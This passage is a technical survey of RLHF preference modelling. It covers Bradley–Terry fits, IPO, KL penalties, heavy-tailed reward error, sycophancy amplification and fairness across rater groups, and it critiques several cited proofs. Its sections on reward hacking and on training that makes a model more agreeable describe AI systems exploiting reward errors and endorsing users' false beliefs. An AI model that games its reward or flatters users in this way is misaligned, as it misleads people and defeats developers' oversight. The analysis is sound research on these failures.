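One experiment used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the rater, who wanted information 70% of the time and brevity 30%. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did so in fewer than half. This is because the three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, so the rater picks each of them only about 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 answer 30% of the time.

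Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices. Pairing the chosen answer with each rejected one doesn't help here. GPT-3.5 gets three wins when the rater wants brevity, but GPT-4 gets only one win over GPT-3.5 when the rater wants information. GPT-3.5 therefore wins 56% of the pairs that include both models. A full ranking, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, avoids this because a rater who wants information ranks all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer.

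Some methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, uses the language model's own log-probabilities as rewards. Xu and colleagues show that if a view with 60% support has 10 equivalent wordings and the other view has 100, a model trained this way gives the more popular view only 13% of the time. The preference-matching penalty also favored the view with more wordings.

### Nearly certain preferences

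*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that, if the model is flexible enough, the logistic loss is lowest when the reward gap between two answers equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first answer. This gap is 2.2 when p is 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100%, no finite gap minimizes the loss.

Training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the KL penalty. An infinite gap therefore leaves only the preferred answer, however strong the penalty is. Such gaps can arise when each pair has only one label, since every win share is then 0 or 1. In practice, limits on training time and penalties on large rewards keep the gaps finite, so those settings partly determine how strongly the model favours one answer.

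Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry reward and maximises the probability of winning a comparison:

E[P(y ≻ y′)] − β·KL(π || π_ref),

where y comes from the model in training and y′ from the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. The derivation of the usual optimum applies here too, with the reward replaced by an answer's average win rate. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the reference odds by at most e^(1/β).

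Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers and the rater always prefers one of them. If comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the preferred answer 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The penalty again keeps the model from always giving the preferred answer, although with a small β it rarely gives the other one.

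IPO does not correct the order of the answers, because it ranks them by win rate, which is the same weighted Borda count that orders an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit. In the seven-rater example, copying C would also put B first under IPO.

### Does a small departure require far more comparisons?

Guo (2026) claims in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that even a tiny departure from the Bradley–Terry formula greatly increases the amount of data needed. According to Guo, ranking n answers whose rewards are at least Δ apart takes on the order of n log n/Δ² comparisons when the formula is exact, but n²/γ² when choice probabilities can differ from it by γ. For 500 answers and γ = 0.1, the second expression is 25 million. Guo estimates from studies of annotator disagreement that real values of γ are between 0.06 and 0.14.

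The theorem assumes that developers choose pairs uniformly at random and that an adversary chooses the departures from the Bradley–Terry rule to hide the correct order. The required accuracy is unclear because the main proof is about recovering the whole ranking, while the appendix is about finding only the best answer.

Neither argument proves the n²/γ² rate. The appendix derives a minimum of log n/(4γ²) comparisons, which is about 155 in the example above, and then equates this with n²/γ² without justification. Combining the steps in the main text gives a bound proportional to n²γ²/Δ², which shrinks to zero as γ does.

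The claimed rate of n²/γ² also falls as γ grows, when it should rise or stay the same. The appendix defines a departure of level γ as a difference of at most γ, so raters within 0.01 of the formula are also within 0.1 of it. Handling every case at the 0.1 level must therefore take at least as many comparisons as at the 0.01 level, but the claimed rate is 100 times smaller at 0.1. The claim that any γ above zero causes the jump also conflicts with the appendix, where the old rate still applies when γ is below Δ/n.

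In Guo's simulations, a departure of γ = 0.01 from the Bradley–Terry rule raised the number of comparisons needed from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 answers and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500 answers. Both larger totals are about 3.1 comparisons per pair, which fits growth in proportion to the number of pairs. But three comparisons are too few to detect a 51–49 preference, so the simulations must have used a much easier standard of success than getting every such pair right.

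The n²/γ² rate applies to a different problem, finding which item the rater prefers in every pair when preferences need not follow any pattern. In that case, only direct comparisons of A and B show which one the rater prefers. Detecting a preference of 50% plus γ takes on the order of 1/γ² comparisons, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Here γ is the size of the preference, not the departure from Bradley–Terry.

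An ordinary reward model needs much less data because it only has to estimate each answer's average win rate. For n answers, estimating these rates to within ε takes on the order of n log n/ε² random comparisons, whether or not the Bradley–Terry formula is right. A departure of at most γ from the formula changes each win rate by at most γ, so it can reverse the order of two answers only if their win rates under the formula differ by less than 2γ, or 10 percentage points when γ = 0.05. More data will not correct these reversals, but a small departure does not sharply increase the amount of data needed.

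Counting possible answers can also be misleading, because a reward model learns features that many answers share. Yao, He and Gastpar show in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that if only k of d features affect the reward, the best achievable error after n comparisons is on the order of (k/n)·log(d/k), which does not include the number of possible answers.

Even when a rater follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, sample-size guarantees can greatly overstate how many comparisons are needed. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) considers items whose scores are spread like draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants, an earlier theorem required about nine billion comparisons per compared pair, while the newer one requires about 125.

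Guo also recommends fitting a separate reward model instead of using DPO when raters depart from the Bradley–Terry rule. In a simulation with γ = 0.1, the separate model achieved an expected reward of 0.886, compared with 0.824 for DPO. But Xu and colleagues' proof that the two methods share an optimum holds however raters choose, provided a best-fitting reward exists. The difference must therefore come from limited data, limited networks or imperfect optimisation.

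### Tests of richer models on real data

Recent experiments on real preference data have mostly added information to the labels without changing the choice rule. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to output both an ordinary score, fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, and predicted ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline at scoring answers.

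Zhang and colleagues also used the rewards to train a 2-billion-parameter chatbot on prompts unlike those in the reward data. The joint model led to better answers than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, even when the researchers used only its single score. Another reward model, not people, judged the answers. Because the joint model keeps the Bradley–Terry loss, the gain reflects the benefit of attribute ratings, not the harm from using the Bradley–Terry formula.

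Labels can also include reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies reward models that write a critique before choosing an answer. Judged by similarity to human critiques, a correct choice came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rewarding critiques that matched human ones improved two smaller models more than rewarding correct choices alone. Under both rewards, the models choose by writing text, so this comparison doesn't test the Bradley–Terry formula either.

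Yao and colleagues come closer to a controlled experiment because they fit different methods to the same labels. On language-model preference data, methods that assume only a few features matter needed fewer comparisons and predicted choices more accurately than the ordinary fit. But these methods still give each answer a single reward and assume that choices depend on the difference between rewards, so they would also fail on similar answers and cycles.

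## Does the KL penalty contain errors in the reward?

Every fitted reward contains errors, which can come from pooling raters who disagree, from choices that break the Bradley–Terry rule, or from too little data. Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the effect of these errors by keeping the trained model close to the reference model, whose answers the raters judged. How well this works depends on how large the errors are and which answers they affect.

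### Errors in the exponent

At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for the answer and β is the weight on the KL penalty. If the reward model overrates one answer by δ, training multiplies that answer's odds against any other by an extra factor of e^(δ/β).

Reward errors that average zero do not cancel out, because overrated answers gain more probability than underrated ones lose. Suppose the reward model scores one kind of answer correctly on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation s. If there are very many answers of this kind, their combined weight grows by an extra factor of e^(s²/(2β²)), where β is the KL coefficient. At β = 0.1, this factor is 1.6 for s = 0.1 and 90 for s = 0.3, so training favours the kinds of answer that the reward model scores least reliably.

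### A reward that pays for the wrong thing

Errors can also be systematic. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the comparisons happen to reward, and α is the weight on acceptability. When α is 1, training raises average acceptability at any β. Gans then gives an example with α = 0.6 in which training lowers it. The last three columns follow from the formula for the optimum.

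| Answer | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward | Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 49% | 77% | 77% | 31% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 49% | 19% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 2% | 4% | 23% | 69% |
| Average acceptability | | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

On the reference model's answers, the reward looks reliable because its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. Its one serious mistake is on C, which the reference model gives 2% of the time. Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces B with A. Average acceptability peaks at about 0.86 near β = 0.035, drops below the reference model's level when β is under about 0.008, and approaches 0.4 as C replaces the other answers. These values of β depend on the scale of the rewards.

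The harm comes from the link between the spurious score and acceptability. If the two were independent among the reference model's answers, training would multiply the weight of every level of acceptability by the same extra factor, the average of e^((1−α)s/β). The factor would cancel, and average acceptability would rise at every β. This argument requires that factor to be finite, which it isn't always.

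### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−kx) for every positive k.

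Their main theorem assumes that the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Then for any M and any ε > 0, there is a model whose average reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference model is less than ε.

This happens because very high rewards can raise the average reward with little KL divergence. Suppose a share q of the reference model's answers have rewards above t. Raising this share to p adds roughly p·t to the average reward and about p·log(p/q) to the KL divergence, so the divergence per unit of added reward is about log(p/q)/t. With heavy tails, q shrinks so slowly that this ratio falls towards zero as t grows.

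For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the reference model has a reward above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, so the average reward is 1.5. The table shows the results for a model that gives answers with rewards above t a fraction 10/t of the time and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions.

| Threshold t | Answers above t | Average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
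|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

In the third row, 99.9% of answers come from the reference model's usual range. If the other 0.1% score so highly only because of error, users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true value is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. A model can therefore have a tiny KL divergence and a huge measured reward without any real improvement.

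The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy-tailed rewards, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β, because a model can keep p fixed and gain without limit by raising t. The result therefore depends on the details of training. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence also grows, possibly along with true value. They are more worried about setups that adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target. Once the measured reward is large, a model can raise it further at the same KL divergence by making its rare high-error answers more extreme while its other answers get worse.

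### Errors with light tails

The result reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues state that if true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimum's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Their printed proof assumes this conclusion partway through, but the cancelling factor from the previous example gives a direct argument. When the error X is independent of V, it multiplies the weight of every level of V by the same factor, so the average true value is the same as if the model had been trained on V itself.

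Suppose true quality V and reward error X are both normal with mean zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, training raises the average measured reward by 10, of which 2 is real. Halving β doubles both numbers. Most of the departure from the reference model increases the error, but quality still improves.

The theorem needs tails that fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do. Light tails are not enough, because the definition counts exponential tails as light. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), each additional unit of reward adds about one unit of KL divergence, however large t is. For any β below 1, the penalty is less than the gain in reward, so the objective again has no maximum.

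### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues consider the Llama texts more relevant, because a real reference model does not produce random tokens.

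Sampling 16,000 texts reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the study also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama would almost never produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence. The search therefore found no way to gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

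A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. A real system can still gain a lot of reward for a small KL penalty, as in the theorem, if large enough rewards occur at common enough answers. These tests showed no sign of that in two reward models of at most 7 billion parameters.

The KL penalty can fail even when errors in the reward are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that in 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true quality fell when training moved the model too far from the reference model. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not cause this, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

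Kwa and colleagues show why independence matters with an example in which the true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every true value, but its standard deviation is 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and the error is always zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher measured reward therefore picks answers with large errors, whose true value cannot exceed 1. The average true value tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because answers with true values near 1 need slightly less error to be selected. With either limit, the average true value stops improving while the measured reward keeps rising.

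### Low error on the training data

If the reward model's error is at most δ on every answer, its estimate of any model's expected reward is also off by at most δ. The model that maximises the penalised objective under the learned reward is therefore within 2δ of the best possible value of that objective under the true reward. The exponential weighting by reward can change the probabilities enormously, but mostly among answers of similar value.

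Training does not guarantee that the learned reward is accurate for every answer. Raters compare answers sampled from the reference model, so the learned reward is accurate on average over common answers but may be badly wrong about rare ones. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study the resulting regret, the gap between the true reward of the trained model and that of the best alternative, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

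Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 99.99% of the time and an odd one 0.01% of the time. The odd answer's true reward is 2 lower than the ordinary one's, but the reward model scores it 1 higher. About one in 5,000 random pairs would include the odd answer, so the mistake raises the average Bradley–Terry loss by only 0.00017, or about 0.02%. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odd answer's odds by e^10, about 22,000, so the trained model gives it 69% of the time. The average true reward is then 1.4 lower than the reference model's, even though the reward model's average error on the reference model's answers was negligible.

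Huang and colleagues measure this risk with a model's coverage coefficient, the average of π/π_ref over the model's own answers. It equals 1 for the reference model and about 4,700 for the trained model in the example. They describe a common guarantee in the theory of learning from fixed datasets, in which the amount of data needed depends only on the coverage of the model one wants to match. A method with this guarantee is never much worse than any well-covered model, including the reference model. According to earlier work they cite, standard RLHF and DPO need data that cover every model the training could choose.

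They conclude that existing methods make poor use of the data, so better algorithms could reduce the problem. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's answers. This penalty grows much more than KL when a rare answer becomes common. In the example, a χ² penalty at β = 0.1 would limit the odd answer to 0.06%. But it would do the same if the odd answer really were better, since the penalty depends only on how rare an answer is.

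Their method, χPO, is a one-line change to DPO. They prove that it has the guarantee assuming Bradley–Terry preferences. For general preferences, where the aim is a Nash equilibrium, they prove that no method can have it.

### Stronger penalties and cautious rewards

The Rényi divergence of order 2 in the heavy-tail table is the logarithm of the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference model's answers. It rises from row to row while the KL divergence falls, so a penalty based on it would discourage the trade. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence keeps the measured reward finite for a family of heavy tails. In its experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to attack the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties restrained extreme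 rewards better than the KL penalty. Limiting the measured reward does not by itself show that the remaining gain is real.

Another approach lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each answer's single reward with a distribution and derive the cautious reward

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

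For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, r̃ equals μ − s²/(2β). The subtraction exactly offsets the advantage that random errors give to unreliably scored answers. When β is large, r̃ is close to the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. The method protects only against uncertainty that is included in the reward model's estimate. In Gans's example, a reward model could give C the wrong score with low estimated uncertainty.

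*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that applying the ordinary KL penalty to each token can reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward, but describes the penalty as restrictive enough to worsen the final model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found in experiments that a penalty on large gradients worked better than the KL penalty. The gradient penalty steers training towards flat regions, where the paper found the reward to be more accurate.

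### When training makes a model more agreeable

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, is an example of reward error. A sycophantic model might, for instance, agree with a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think it can. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an exact condition for when preference-based fine-tuning increases sycophancy.

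Divide the possible answers to such a prompt into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting answers. Adding up the optimal probabilities in each group gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀.

Agreement therefore grows exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. When optimisation is very weak, this compares the two groups' average rewards, but as optimisation gets stronger, the highest rewards in each group matter most.

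The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 2. If the reference model agrees half the time, the trained model agrees 72% of the time at β = 1 but under 1% of the time at β = 0.1, where it almost always gives one of the few corrections with a reward of 2. If the two groups' rewards were swapped, the trained model at β = 0.1 would almost always give one of the few flattering answers with a reward of 2.

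Shapira and colleagues say that a reference model that is confident of the facts is nearly immune to errors in the reward, because the shift towards agreeing with a false claim is proportional to the product of the reference probabilities of agreeing and other answers. That is true only when optimisation is weak. If the reference model agrees 0.1% of the time and agreeing answers have a reward 1 higher than other answers, the trained model agrees 96% of the time with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1.

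They then trace the reward gap to the raters. They measure bias as B, the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model has unlimited data and can give each answer any score, B equals the gap in average reward. B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement more than half the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 10% win only 1%. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time, but B is −0.09, so very weak optimisation reduces agreement. Once β falls below about 10, optimisation increases agreement instead, because the more popular agreeing answers dominate m₁.

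When preferences do not fit the formula, even the sign of B can mislead. In the counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. The reference model gives answer a 10% of the time, b 50%, c 30% and d 10%.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| a over b | 49.1% |
| a over c | 41.4% |
| a over d | 12.6% |
| b over c | 35.6% |
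| b over d | 98.0% |
| c over d | 5.6% |

Training lowers agreement here from 60% to 58% at β = 1 and to 33% at β = 0.1, even though B is 0.32, which suggests that raters favour agreement and that training will increase it. The fitted rewards are −0.27, 0.02, 0.15 and −0.28, so agreeing answers have a lower average reward.

The prediction fails because B and the Bradley–Terry fit weight lopsided votes differently. The 98% vote for b over d has log-odds of 3.9, enough to make B positive. But the fit depends on win shares, where a 98% vote counts for less than twice as much as a 50% vote, and raters chose the agreeing answer in only 48% of comparisons between the two groups. The example also contains a Condorcet cycle, in which b beats d, d beats c and c beats b. Swapping the labels "agree" and "correct" produces the more worrying case, in which raters seem to favour corrections, judging by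 B, but training makes the model more agreeable.

Shapira and colleagues prove that B still predicts the direction if it is large compared with the fitting error. For example, if all the relevant probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the fit is off by five percentage points on average, a B above 0.56, or a preference of about 64% for agreement, guarantees a positive reward gap.

To see how common such gaps are, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, which is a serious problem even though the rewards favoured corrections on most prompts.

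The estimate has weaknesses. The researchers produced the two groups by instructing a model to agree or to correct, so the reward models may have responded to a warmer or more assertive style. At least one prompt guessed the model's favourite colour, and agreeing with that guess is hardly a factual error.

In a second test, the researchers sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction, though the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

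When the user's belief is false, the proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer, equal to β log(m₁/m₀) or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreement rose to 72% at β = 1, subtracting 0.94 returns agreement to 50%. Of all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the corrected one is provably the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained model.

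The correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove sycophancy that was already present. It also requires developers to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief.

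### Positive is not large

With finite rewards and a positive β, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so the optimal model can produce exactly the same answers as the reference model, but with different probabilities. If an answer's reward is R below the highest reward, its probability at the optimum is at least e^(−R/β) times its reference probability. A later round of training with a different reward could make a suppressed answer common again.

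The guaranteed probability can be far too small to matter. In Gans's example, training reduces B's probability from 49% to about one in 1.6 million at β = 0.01 and one in five trillion at β = 0.005. The formula for the optimum describes each prompt separately, so it does not show how easily someone could bypass a model's safeguards by rewording a request.

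## How much do users lose, and do several reward models help?

Most of the theorems so far prove that a reward can fail some raters but don't measure how much worse off those raters are. Researchers have measured the loss either as one group's shortfall against a model trained for that group alone or as the shortfall in average value across all users.

### The cost to a minority

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides raters into groups and defines the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences. For a single pair of answers, this is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first answer. Suppose 80% of raters choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose A 10% of the time. The diversity is 0.8, and the pooled labels favour A 74% of the time, which is 0.16 away from the majority's preferences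 and 0.64 away from the minority's.

They then define a group's alignment gap as the penalised reward it would get from a model trained only for that group, minus what it gets from the single-reward model. By the formula for the optimum, this gap equals β times the KL divergence of the single-reward model from the group's own model. With an even reference model and β = 1, the minority's gap is 1.16 and the majority's is 0.10.

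Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gap:

gap ≥ λ·ε·(1 − η) / (64·β²·L·D²).

Here η is the group's share of the raters, D limits the size of the answers' features, λ measures how well the features tell answers apart, and L is the inverse of the smallest probability given to any answer. ε is the group's diversity from some other group j, minus the largest diversity between j and any third group, so the bound is informative only if the group is farther from j than every other group is. If we list the minority in the example as two identical halves, ε is zero for both, because they are equally far from the majority. The bound is then informative only for the majority, which loses least.

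The printed proof also makes the bound too large by squaring the mismatch between the two rewards but leaving ε(1 − η) unsquared. It assumes that one reward can reproduce the pooled shares exactly, which Shirali and colleagues prove is not possible in general for a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters. The factor 1/β² suggests that the gap grows a hundredfold when β falls from 1 to 0.1. In the example, the gap rises from 1.16 to 2.20, and it cannot exceed 2.20 because that is the full difference between the minority's rewards for the two answers. The exact formula still shows that small, unusual groups lose most in this example.

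### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning one reward model per group and then maximising the reward of the worst-off group. To find the groups, they assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable, refit each model on its own raters, and repeat. During reinforcement learning, each step improves the language model for the group with the lowest current reward.

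They tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open model, using GPT-4 to simulate raters from pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's by each group's standards.

| Tastes of the two groups | Max–min | One reward, equal groups | One reward, groups 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert-level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
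| Concise / detailed | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

When the groups were split 10 to 1, single-reward training left the minority worse off than no preference training. The max–min runs used equal numbers of raters from both groups, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, where the gains range from 0.8 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The pattern is consistent across the three pairs, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

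Max–min training also has a conceptual difficulty. Finding the worst-off group requires comparing reward levels across groups, but preference comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. In the A and B example, suppose each group's less preferred answer has a reward of 0. Max–min training then gives A and B half the time each, however small the minority is. Adding 5 to both of the minority's rewards changes none of its choices, but the majority now always counts as worse off, so the trained model gives A 90% of the time.

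Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild conditions, any rule that combines the groups' rewards for each answer, and whose ranking doesn't depend on such arbitrary constants, must be a weighted average. Developers who want max–min training can set the zero point by convention, for example at the reference model's average reward, but then who counts as worst off depends partly on that convention.

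### The loss in average value

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how well a trained model serves users on average. It assumes that each user assigns every answer x a value u(x) between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(s·(u(x) − u(y))). The sharpness s measures how reliably choices follow values. Gölz and colleagues write s as β, but this report uses β for the KL weight. If users 99% of the time choose an answer of value 1 over one of value 0, s is about 4.6.

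The measure of loss here is distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the trained model's average value, assuming unlimited comparisons. The best achievable average value is the highest among models whose KL divergence from the reference model stays under a set limit. This limit produces the same optima as a KL penalty.

Some loss is unavoidable because, as shown earlier, pooled comparisons do not determine average values. Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At s = 4.6, every pair of answers splits the users almost evenly. The special answer has an average value of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but the pooled labels do not distinguish it from the others, so a method that has to choose among many answers will almost certainly miss it and lose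 a factor of 2.3 in average value.

Nash learning never does worse than the worst case of this kind. The chance that a user prefers x to y exceeds one half by at most s·(u(x)/4 − ℓ·u(y)), where 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s is its average slope up to a gap of s. Averaging over users replaces u with average values. The Nash solution wins at least half the time against every allowed model, including the one with the best average value, so its own average is at least 4ℓ times the best. Therefore

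distortion ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (s/2)·(1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

and Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less when each user supplies one comparison.

The guarantees for RLHF are weaker, and DPO shares them.

| Method | Distortion at s = 4.6 | Distortion at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| RLHF or DPO, no KL limit | at most 5.5 | at most 25 |
| RLHF or DPO, KL limit, skewed choice of pairs | at least 6.4 | at least 640 |

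The last row comes from a construction with three answers. At s = 4.6, suppose 96% of users value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so the fit puts B above A, although A would beat B 70% of the time if raters compared them directly. The reference model almost never gives C, so training mainly shifts probability between A and B, and it shifts it to B. The average value is then 0.04, whereas A would give 0.21.

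If developers don't draw the two answers in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any sharpness. Nash learning keeps its guarantee with or without independent draws because it uses each pair's own result. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model, which is the standard procedure. The example above does not settle this, because its comparisons mostly involve an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives.

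### Typical losses

The worst-case populations are unusual. The factor of 640 requires a minority of about one user in 6,000 and users who choose the best answer over the worst 99.995% of the time. The ratios also depend on where the value scale starts. Users who get an answer worth 0.1 instead of 0.2 lose half the value, but if fluency and relevance add 0.7 to both answers, the same difference is a loss of 11%.

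*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion on data where the values are known. In a public tasting, 3,369 people rated four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison per person, trained on most of the data, and used the remaining ratings to compute how much each of six overlapping groups lost compared with the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, a case where the worst-case bound is infinite. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average distortion of only 1.28, meaning the group got about 78% of the achievable value.

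This result is only mildly reassuring because serving a coffee at random had a distortion of just 1.12, so there was little value to lose. Nash learning also served the worst-off group worse than random choice did. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. Random choice had a distortion of 1.74, partly because two of the answers were wrong, and Nash learning had a distortion of 1.36. Neither study included RLHF, so its typical distortion remains unmeasured.

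### The RLHF trilemma

A much stronger claim comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They hold that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once, and that for a global population the cost of being both representative and robust grows exponentially with the number of context dimensions. The three properties have formal definitions:

- Representativeness: the estimate of the model's average value to the population, derived from the reward model, is within ε of the true average.
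- Tractability: the number of samples and the amount of computation grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.
- Robustness: for a random disturbance, such as an adversarial prompt or poisoned data, the average value stays above a threshold V_min with probability at least 1 − δ.

This definition of representativeness concerns how accurately a developer estimates a model's average value, not whom the model serves. Suppose a model is worth 1 to 80% of people and 0 to the rest. Its average value is 0.8, so a developer who estimates 0.8 has a perfectly representative model, even though a fifth of people get nothing from it. Accurate estimates are useful for evaluation, but Sahoo and colleagues' own examples, such as raters in Tokyo and San Francisco with different norms of politeness, are about whom the model serves.

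Estimating an average also takes relatively few ratings. If people report values between 0 and 1, the ratings of about 38,000 randomly chosen people give the average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues put the requirement at 10 to 100 million samples. The real obstacle is that comparisons do not reveal these values, however many people compare answers.

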